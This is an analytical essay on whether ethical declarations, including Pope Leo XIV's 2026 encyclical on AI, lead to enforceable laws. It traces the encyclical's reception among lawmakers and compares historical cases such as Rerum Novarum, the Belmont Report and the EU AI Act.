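The Jesuits were among the first to take the encyclical to lawmakers. On 2 June, the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what the encyclical implied for AI policy (Desciak, 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*).

The US bishops' conference has a lobbyist working on AI. Anthony Granado, its associate general secretary, told the National Catholic Register that everyone he talked to was "excited about Pope Leo". Politicians have reason to be polite to a bishops' representative, so this is weak evidence of what they will do. But the conference is at least pressing for legislation, whereas most American bishops never mentioned climate change in their newspaper columns after *Laudato si'*.

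Granado calls the Kids Online Safety Act a "good start". The bill would require online platforms to add safety features for minors, and it would cover some recommendation algorithms and chatbots. It has 76 co-sponsors from both parties and has been stuck in the Senate since 2025, before the encyclical. If it passes, its supporters may well quote Leo, but its sponsors did not get the idea from him.

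In Minnesota, legislative staff asked the Catholic conference's chaplain to lead a study group on the encyclical. The state's bishops had supported a bill to stop minors using AI chatbots for recreation, but it failed in the 2026 session, which had to end by 18 May, a week before the encyclical appeared. Jason Adkins, who runs the Minnesota conference, says the issue is still a priority. Most state legislatures begin new sessions in January, so 2027 will be the first year many of them could consider bills whose drafters had read the encyclical.

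Leo has also lobbied in person. On 21 August he told the International Catholic Legislators Network, a group of Christians in public office, that the world needs "political authority guided by conscience", and called on its members to establish oversight of AI (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life*).

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes Apple's headquarters, met the pope in August during a trip that was mostly about security and competition with China. He then wrote about the encyclical to the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to his office's *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI* (2026), he asked how they intended to align their technology with the encyclical and how they would prevent mass unemployment.

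The National Catholic Reporter, which described the letters in September, mentions no reply from any of the eight companies. Khanna was the senior Democrat on a committee that Republicans controlled, so he could not compel answers. The companies could also answer his main question without changing anything, since each can point to some commitment to human welfare. Khanna was already criticising the industry before the encyclical gave him a standard he could cite without seeming partisan. In February he had given a talk at Stanford on whether "the oligarchs or the people" would control AI.

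Other politicians have mostly used the encyclical to support views they already held. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference. Senator Amy Klobuchar welcomed the pope's concern for children and mentioned the Take It Down Act, which was already in force and bans publishing sexual images of people without their consent.

JD Vance, the Catholic vice-president, has promoted AI and belongs to an administration that dislikes regulating it. But on 28 May he told graduates of the US Air Force Academy that he wanted to "endorse" the pope's concerns about AI in war. He said decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines" (Scanlon, 2026, *Washington Roundup*). Three months earlier, the administration had punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare.

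Vance's speech did not change that policy. A 2012 Pentagon directive had already called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, so he could endorse the pope without contradicting the armed forces' stated position. In May 2025, before Leo wrote about AI, Vance had said that moral leadership on the subject was the Church's job because Washington was "not equipped" to offer it, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026).

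None of the bills discussed in the National Catholic Register's survey of Catholic lobbying cites the encyclical, and those before Congress predate it. This is unsurprising after a few months, given that Minnesota and Oregon passed their minimum wage laws 22 years after *Rerum Novarum*.

### Anthropic at the Vatican

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch in the Vatican's Synod Hall. PBS (2026) noted that Leo criticised AI companies while hosting one of them, and that Anthropic was then fighting the Trump administration in court. The dispute was partly about autonomous weapons, on which the company and the pope largely agree. Appearing with the pope made Anthropic's side of the contract dispute look like a moral stand as well. Having someone who builds AI systems at the launch also helped the Vatican, by making it harder to dismiss the encyclical as the work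 of clerics who did not understand the technology.

Neither Anthropic nor the Vatican appears to have taken its view of autonomous weapons from the other. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, three months before the encyclical. Vatican diplomats had been arguing against autonomous weapons at the United Nations for about a decade, and in 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

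An invitation to speak shows only that the two sides have access to each other. Olah could still help the encyclical influence Anthropic, since as a founder he can raise the pope's concerns with colleagues who decide how to train and sell its models. Good evidence of that influence would be the company changing Claude's written rules or turning down a contract, and citing the encyclical in explaining why.

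Silicon Valley executives have had such access for nearly a decade through the Minerva Dialogues, a series of private conversations with Church leaders that has included people from Google and LinkedIn, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Google still deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. The talks may have influenced individual executives, but they did not prevent the kind of decision the Vatican most wanted to prevent. For now, Olah's appearance is better described as good publicity for both sides.

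### Sceptics and opponents

Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI and emerging technology programme at the Brookings Institution, does not expect the encyclical to be "a driver for any sort of legislation", but she thinks it could influence important conversations about AI. She previously led the American standards institute's work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, so she knows how slowly guidance turns into practice. Experts whom Fortune quoted at the launch were more hopeful and expected policymakers to use the encyclical as a benchmark.

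The National Catholic Reporter presents the support of Khanna and of Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as a sign of the encyclical's staying power. Gates wrote in August that it "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done". But an essay and eight letters are part of a conversation, which is the kind of influence Tabassi predicted. She would be wrong if a legislature passed something it would otherwise have rejected, and it is too early to know whether one will.

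The economist Daron Acemoglu welcomes the encyclical but argues in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (Acemoglu, 2026) that Leo stops short of questioning the industry's main goal, which is to build machines that imitate people and can therefore replace them. Acemoglu would prefer AI that does what people cannot, such as diagnostic tools that help an electrician or a nurse do more. He doubts the usual reply that governments can compensate the losers afterwards, because four decades of digital automation have concentrated the gains at the top. He asks for antitrust enforcement, rules on autonomous weapons and public investment in AI that complements workers.

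A list like Acemoglu's would give legislators more guidance. It would also commit the Church to economic judgements that many Catholics dispute and that Church teaching normally leaves to lawmakers. Leo's text already contains a usable rule on autonomous weapons, so the criticism applies more to what he wrote about work and corporate power.

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, praised Leo for stating that AI must serve human dignity but rejected his remedy. He asked how anybody could stop governments with "sweeping power over AI development" from using it to censor and control citizens. The objection is serious, and Leo shares part of the worry, since he also warns against invasive surveillance. "Independent oversight" might answer it if the overseers were independent of governments as well as companies, but the phrase alone does not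 guarantee that.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, said that by calling for regulation the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent". He was presumably making the familiar argument that rules would slow American companies and help China overtake them. That argument applies to one country regulating alone, and has less force against the international rules that Leo also wants.

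Hardly anyone opposes the word "dignity". The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute welcomed the encyclical the day after its release. Its statement, *AFPI Responds to Pope's Encyclical* (Thayer, 2026), also praised the administration for having "led the way" in overseeing AI. An official can therefore quote Leo on dignity while opposing nearly everything he asks governments to do.

### Did the encyclical produce the June executive order?

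*Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, an article in Letters from Leo, a newsletter about the pope, makes the boldest claim so far. According to its subheading, Leo is "quickly changing the status quo" in Washington, since within days of the encyclical Vance had quoted it to cadets and Trump had signed "an AI order he had shelved".

The order, signed on 2 June, is mostly about defending government computers and critical infrastructure from hackers. It also requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable AI models. A developer can ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

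The dates rule out a large part of the claim.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities |
| 15 May | Leo signs the encyclical |
| 21 May | Trump calls off a ceremony for signing the executive order |
| 22 May | A leaked draft of the order becomes public |
| 25 May | The Vatican releases the encyclical |
| 28 May | Vance endorses the pope's concerns about AI in war |
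| 2 June | Trump signs the order |

The White House had an order ready four days before the encyclical became public, so the encyclical cannot have been the source of the order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. The encyclical could only have influenced the changes made after 25 May or Trump's decision to revive the plan.

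Comparing the leaked draft with the signed order suggests that the encyclical had little influence on the changes. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts "nearly identical". Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that the period of government access had shrunk from up to 90 days to up to 30. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), adds that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, and that the Secretary of Commerce had been added to the list of officials to consult. The main revision after the encyclical's release therefore reduced oversight, though Leo had asked for more.

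The order's language does not resemble Leo's either. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, does not mention the pope or human dignity. It promises to enhance "our global AI dominance", a week after Leo had called for AI to stop being "an instrument of domination". Officials had nearly finished the text before they could have read the encyclical, so they are unlikely to have rephrased his ideas to hide their source.

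The people involved give other reasons. According to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026), the plan followed the announcement of Mythos, after which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model's ability to find software flaws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as cybersecurity, infrastructure and American leadership in AI. When Trump postponed the order, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him shortly before.

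The National Catholic Register reports that Granado saw the order as a turning point for the administration, but it does not quote him as crediting the encyclical, although he had good reason to claim a success for the Church. He said that, as he understood it, the White House was having "an internal debate", and he encouraged the administration to listen to its constituents and to religious and political voices from both parties. The lack of such a quote is only weak evidence that the encyclical did not cause the order, because he may not have been asked about the cause.

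We cannot observe how the White House would have acted without the encyclical, but its position on 21 May, before it received the encyclical, is a reasonable substitute. By then the order already had powerful supporters. Bessent reportedly wanted it signed, and so did OpenAI, according to Semafor. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just asked the president for a stricter measure, mandatory testing of advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also notes that much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI. All of this pressure existed before the encyclical and continued after it.

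The encyclical almost certainly did not shape the order's contents, and it probably had little to do with Trump's decision to sign it. It came out between 21 May and 2 June, when Trump changed his mind for reasons that remain unexplained, and Vance is the obvious person to have carried its message to him. But Vance's speech was about weapons, which the order does not regulate, and Semafor reports that the order's opponents had found sympathisers on Vance's own staff. A memo or a witness showing that Vance cited Leo while arguing for the order would greatly strengthen the case that the encyclical influenced Trump, but nobody has produced one. The shorter access period is a simpler explanation, because it gave the order's opponents part of what they wanted.

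## Which intermediaries and conditions go with concrete change

Most of the declarations that led to an enforceable rule were helped by somebody turning the principle into a requirement that an inspector or judge could check, and by a legislature, court or government department already dealing with the problem. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well wording, testimony, timing and comparison connect each declaration to what followed.

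| Declaration and issuer | How specific | Intermediary | Instrument | Years | Enforcement | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII, 1891: United States | Just wage, no figure | Ryan, O'Hara, Gleason, Consumers' League | Minnesota and Oregon wage laws, 1913 | 22 | Oregon: commission, fines, jail | Moderate for the campaigners' motives, weak for the laws |
| The same: Australia | Same | Higgins, a judge | Harvester ruling, 1907 | 16 | Excise duty, then court awards | Weak: one likely borrowed phrase |
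| The same: Belgium | Same | Christian democrats | Labour laws, 1896–1905 | 5–14 | Binding law | Moderate for who supported the laws, weak for their content |
| The same: Germany | Same | Centre Party | Labour law, 1891 | 17 days | Binding law | Almost none |
| *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI, 1931: Austria | Occupational bodies, few details | Dollfuss | Constitution, 1934 | 3 | Left to the government, which set up two of seven bodies | Strong for the language, weak for the dictatorship |
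| The same: Ireland | Same | De Valera and his clerical advisers | Senate panels, 1937 | 6 | Binding, but parties control the elections | Moderate |
| The same: European Union | Subsidiarity, a general rule | German states, Christian democrats, Delors | Maastricht Treaty, 1992 | 61 | Parliaments' objections, EU court | Strong for the wording |
| *Laudato si'*, Francis, 2015 | Drastic emission cuts, no target | Vatican diplomats, Catholic groups | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Under 1 | No penalty for missing targets | Weak |
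| OECD principles and EU guidelines, 2019 | Exact definition, general requirements | Commission officials | AI Act, 2024 | 5 | Fines, with the main duties postponed | Strong for the content, weak for having a law at all |
| Company AI principles generally | Broad values | Ethics staff | Reviews, tests, new jobs | Varies | Managers | Weak |
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 | Four excluded uses | Protesting staff, executives | Company policy | 0 | Google itself, until 2025 | Moderate for a few sales decisions |
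| Anthropic's limits on military use | Two prohibited uses | Company leaders | Pentagon contract, 2025 | 0 | Refusal to change the terms | Strong |
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Six months, named threshold | None inside the laboratories | None | – | None | None for a pause |
| White House and Seoul commitments, 2023–24 | Seoul: a document by a deadline | Wiener, Newsom's experts | California's SB 53, 2025 | 1–2 | Fines of up to $1 million | Strong for the content |
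| *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV, 2026 | One firm rule, on lethal decisions | Bishops' lobbyists, Khanna | None yet | – | None | Too early |

Four rows concern the same letter by Leo XIII, which made some difference in Belgium and almost none in Germany. Because the text was identical in Oregon, Melbourne, Brussels and Berlin, the difference in effect must come from what people in each country did with it, and when.

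### Organised supporters

Belgian Christian democrats had the support of workers' associations and, after 1893, of voters. Oregon's campaigners worked through the Consumers' League. Groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch helped add prohibitions to the EU's AI Act that the Commission had not proposed. All three efforts needed votes in a legislature, which an organisation could help to win.

Having an organisation did not guarantee concrete change, though. Ireland was overwhelmingly Catholic, but its government still shelved a bishop's plan for vocational councils. Most American bishops had a regular newspaper column but never mentioned climate change in it. Some intermediaries also brought about change without a movement. Higgins set the wage as a judge, and Commission officials adopted the OECD's definition of AI for practical reasons.

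*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives a general account of how norms spread between countries in three stages. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about what is right, persuade some governments to adopt the norm, usually working through an organisation. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. In the second stage, called a cascade, enough states have adopted the norm that others quickly follow, because their leaders want to belong and to be well thought of. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

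Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. After campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, it took until 1930 for 20 countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Every country that acted before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some later acted with none. The first 20 countries were about a third of all states at the time, and they suggest that a cascade rarely starts with a smaller share. The campaign against landmines also fits this pattern, since about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997 and more than 120 had signed a treaty by the end of that year.

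All 193 of UNESCO's members adopted the AI principles in its Recommendation in 2021, but this is not comparable to the suffrage figures, which count countries that changed their laws rather than countries that approved of votes for women. Far fewer than a third of the world's states have a general AI law, even if each of the EU's 27 members counts separately. On this account, AI is therefore still at the stage where domestic campaigners matter most.

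The theory describes past successes better than it predicts new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody can say in advance when a norm will reach its tipping point, and that many never do. Many of the people who organised for women's suffrage also organised an international campaign against alcohol, which failed. One explanation they discuss is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and few steps separate the cause from the harm. The EU's quick ban on "nudification" apps roughly fits, since the victims were easy to identify, although the harm was not bodily. By this explanation, a limit on autonomous weapons should also gain support, yet Anthropic was the only AI company to refuse when the Pentagon asked several to drop such limits.

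### Somebody who makes the principle measurable

Once Ryan, Gleason and Higgins worked out figures for Leo XIII's just wage, people could check whether an employer was paying it. The Seoul commitments on AI could also be checked, because anyone could see whether a company had published a safety framework by February 2025. By contrast, Commission officials left environmental and social well-being out of the AI Act's binding requirements because they could not see how to make them precise enough.

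Whoever supplies the measure for a principle also makes policy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that "fairness" and "dignity" have several defensible meanings that lead to different rules, so agreeing on the word only postpones the disagreement. He concludes that each step from principle to rule needs its own justification, because broad support for the principle does not carry over to the rule. The last step can matter a lot, as in Oregon, where the state's commission set its first minimum wages below the living costs that Gleason's survey had found.

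*Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) reports that many ethics codes in the Gulf states demand "algorithmic transparency" without audit procedures or thresholds for escalating a problem, so compliance staff have little to apply. It also says such codes can serve as "proto-statutes", which accustom companies, lawyers and auditors to duties that a legislature may impose later. California's law on safety frameworks grew out of voluntary practice in much this way. Whether the Gulf codes also lead to laws depends on whether those governments have the institutions to write and enforce them.

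There are exceptions in both directions. The 2023 pause letter specified which AI systems it covered and how long the pause should last, but no laboratory complied. Subsidiarity entered the Maastricht Treaty partly because it was vague enough to suit governments that wanted opposite things, but the EU's courts have made little use of it since. Vague wording seems to help a principle get into a legal text but then make it hard to enforce.

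### A legislature or court already at work

Higgins had to define a "fair and reasonable" wage because the Australian parliament had put those words in a statute. European heads of government were asking for action on AI before the expert group wrote its guidelines, and California's legislature had passed a stricter AI bill the year before SB 53. Officials in these cases already had a question to answer, and a declaration gave them all or part of an answer.

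The same fact limits how much credit the declaration deserves, which is why the table often rates attribution as strong for an instrument's wording but weak for its existence.

A declaration can also come too late to affect a law. Germany's labour law was almost finished when *Rerum Novarum* appeared, and so was Trump's executive order on AI when the Vatican released *Magnifica Humanitas*. The 1931 statement of subsidiarity came before anyone was drafting a European treaty, and it was taken up only when the German states needed a principle to defend their powers. A declaration is most likely to affect a law if it is available while officials are looking for ideas and have not yet settled the text.

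Oregon is a partial exception, because its legislature was not already drafting a wage law. The campaigners brought it a bill, and hardly anybody voted against it. But the legislators were joining a movement that had already produced such laws elsewhere.

### A sponsor with power to enforce

A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) cited by Mittelstadt found that having a code of ethics had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built the code into its culture and actively enforced it. This is consistent with the experiment in which software developers who read the ACM's code made much the same choices as those who had not.

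The largest survey of enforcement in AI soft law is by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 per cent of them in the last three years of that period. Their broad definition includes standards, certification schemes and government strategies as well as principles. Public bodies created 36 per cent of the programmes. About 30 per cent of all the programmes had a publicly mentioned mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

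Even that figure is generous, because *Soft law 2.0* counts staff training, a committee or a commitment from senior executives as mechanisms, along with checks by an outside body. Only 12 of the 634 programmes were voluntary bans or moratoriums, the strictest kind, whereas 158 were lists of principles.

Organisations other than courts can enforce standards. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed agreed standards, so scientists who want a career have to comply. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests that insurers, grant funders and consumer protection agencies could do something similar for AI. Governments could also refuse to buy AI that does not meet a standard, but only 44 of the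 634 programmes mention procurement, according to The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022).

Those with the power to enforce ethical principles may not want to, and a powerful sponsor helps only with the principles it is willing to accept. The American government could make its voluntary risk assessments compulsory for its suppliers, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that a company that departs from them faces no legal penalty, only bad publicity. The Pentagon used its buying power to remove ethical limits from contracts. Dollfuss had nearly unlimited power to carry out *Quadragesimo Anno*, but he ignored the part that would have restrained him.

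### Why principles worked better in medicine

Medicine is the usual model for AI ethics, and many AI principles closely resemble the four standard principles of medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. Mittelstadt argues that the resemblance is misleading because medicine had four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors have a common aim, their patients' health, and a legal duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders, and the people their systems affect may be neither customers nor users. Medicine also has a long professional history, and doctors have revised its codes after scandals, while AI developers come from many fields and have no shared idea of what a good developer does. Hospitals and medical boards use tested methods, such as ethics committees and precedents from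 earlier cases, to turn principles into daily decisions. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, whereas an engineer expelled by a professional body such as the IEEE can carry on working.

The history of American research ethics is a good test of this argument. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors watched the course of syphilis in hundreds of Black men without treating them. The study continued until 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg Code set out principles for experiments on people. After a public outcry over this and other abuses, the U.S. Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which created an eleven-member commission to identify the "basic ethical principles" for research on human subjects and recommend how to apply them. No more than five of the members could be researchers who had done such work.

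Congress also required the health secretary to publish each recommendation within 60 days of receiving it, decide on it within another 180, and give the public reasons for any rejection. The act further required any institution that applied for a federal health research grant involving human subjects to have a board that reviewed the research to protect them.

*The Belmont Report* (1979), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The health department, now called HHS, revised its regulations in 1981 with the report as background, and in 1991 other departments adopted a shared version known as the Common Rule. HHS's *45 CFR 46 FAQs* describes the department's regulations as based "in large part" on the report. Under the current rule, reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory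 Text* (2018), officials must follow the Belmont principles when they decide whether the rule covers a study or waive part of it. For most covered research that the government funds, the institution must promise in writing to comply with the rule, and nobody may start work until a review board has approved the research.

The Belmont Report's influence is unusually clear because the binding text names it as a source. But the report explained and improved a system that Congress had already decided to have. The department published its first regulations in 1974, and the act required review boards before the commission had met. Congress also ordered the principles and set a timetable for responding to them, whereas popes and AI ethicists have usually written first and hoped that someone with power would take an interest.

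The case strongly supports Mittelstadt on accountability, but it gives less support to the rest of his argument. Medicine already had a common aim, a long history and duties to patients during the Tuskegee study, and these did not protect the men in it. The Common Rule also covers behavioural research, including government-funded work by psychologists and sociologists, many of whom have no patients or licence. A unified profession therefore seems useful but not essential.

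Researchers' acceptance of the system matters. In *OHRP director discusses Belmont Report impact*, Schwetz, who ran the federal office that oversees the rules, said the regulations "wouldn't be worth much" without people in the research community making sure that others follow them. He also mentioned that the commission had missed the problem of researchers' conflicts of interest, which was not prominent in the 1970s.

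The Belmont system worked because the government could attach conditions to research grants. A government cannot do this with advanced AI models, because private companies pay for most of their development. It would have to use general legislation, as the EU and California have done, or refuse to buy from companies that do not comply. Mittelstadt doubted in 2019 that strong legal accountability for AI would arrive soon. It has started to arrive, though the EU's main duties for high-risk systems will not apply for at least another year.

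### Low cost to those who must comply

Promises are easier to keep when they require little sacrifice. Meta and Amazon gave up little by publishing safety frameworks, and governments gave up nothing by adopting the OECD's definition of AI. Marchant observes in his Carnegie Council essay that guidelines work best when every company gains from following them, for example because its products will work with other companies' products. He expects much more trouble with guidelines that would reduce profits, such as a rule against using AI to manipulate people. Inside companies, too, Carroll and colleagues cite surveys in which developers understood the ethical issues but felt pressure to put performance first.

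Cost can also mean loss of power, which helps explain why Irish politicians accepted the Senate panels but not the vocational councils.

Low cost is still a poor guide to which declarations change anything, because a promise often costs little when the people making it already do what it says. Oregon's manufacturers pledged in 1923 to respect the minimum wage, when few of them paid less than that. The changes that mattered most were expensive. Oregon's first wage orders raised pay enough that one employer fought them to the Supreme Court, and Anthropic risked heavy losses by keeping its two limits.

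In these costly cases, declarations were backed by either a law or committed leaders. Oregon had a law, which made competitors pay too. Anthropic's leaders cared enough to accept the loss, at least on that occasion, but in the same month they dropped the company's promise to pause development. Conviction is less dependable than law because leaders have to choose again each time a commitment requires a sacrifice.

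### Where encyclicals and AI principles are not comparable

The Catholic Church has more than a billion members, and its parishes, schools and newspapers can carry a pope's teaching to them. AI principles have signatories but no members, and the nearest equivalent is a company's staff. Google's employees forced it to give up Project Maven in 2018 but failed to stop its classified contract eight years later.

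Catholics could also vote, so Belgian and German politicians who ignored Catholic workers risked losing seats, and a party that wanted those workers' support had a reason to quote the pope. No party depends on voters loyal to the OECD's principles. People do vote on particular harms from AI, such as risks to children, but a candidate can respond to those worries without having heard of any declaration.

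The instruments in the table took at most five years to follow AI declarations, while some took decades to follow encyclicals. This is partly because AI principles are too recent to have had slow effects. A similar table drawn up in 1898, seven years after *Rerum Novarum*, would have included Belgium's first labour laws but nothing from Australia or the United States. One drawn up in 1938 could not have included the Maastricht Treaty as a result of *Quadragesimo Anno*.

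The most important difference is who writes the text. Leo XIII was telling other people how to run their factories, whereas companies that publish AI principles are describing limits on themselves and so have a reason to choose limits they can accept. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI, reports scholars' warnings that publishing an ethics statement can take the place of real accountability.

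A company that writes its own principles needs no outside intermediary to put them into practice. Google's executives could apply theirs to a contract the day after publishing them, whereas Leo had to wait for people like Ryan and Higgins to act on his. But a company can also withdraw a commitment, as Google did when it deleted its weapons pledge. Employers could ignore *Rerum Novarum* but could not withdraw it, and reformers were still quoting it decades later. OECD and UNESCO principles fall between the two, because governments wrote them to guide both companies and themselves.

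### What well-known cases leave out

The declarations in the table are well known largely because people believe they had an effect. Most encyclicals never became part of an argument about legislation, and Gutierrez and Marchant's 634 programmes include hundreds that few people outside the field have heard of. The table therefore cannot show how often declarations succeed, and anyone who treated it as a typical sample would greatly overestimate their chances.

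Choosing famous cases also makes the conditions look more reliable than they are. Finding an organised body of supporters behind every successful declaration would prove little if most failed ones had supporters too, and nobody has studied the failures. The pause letter and the Irish vocational councils help a little, but these failures received far more publicity than the average set of AI guidelines. Research on norms has the same weakness, since historians are more likely to write about suffrage and landmines than about campaigns that disappeared.

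The conditions also tend to occur together. Oregon had campaigners, a survey that produced a figure, recent laws to copy and a commission with power to fine employers. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much each condition contributed or whether one alone would have been enough. A better study would draw declarations at random from a list such as Gutierrez and Marchant's, before anyone knew their outcomes, and follow each one for several decades.
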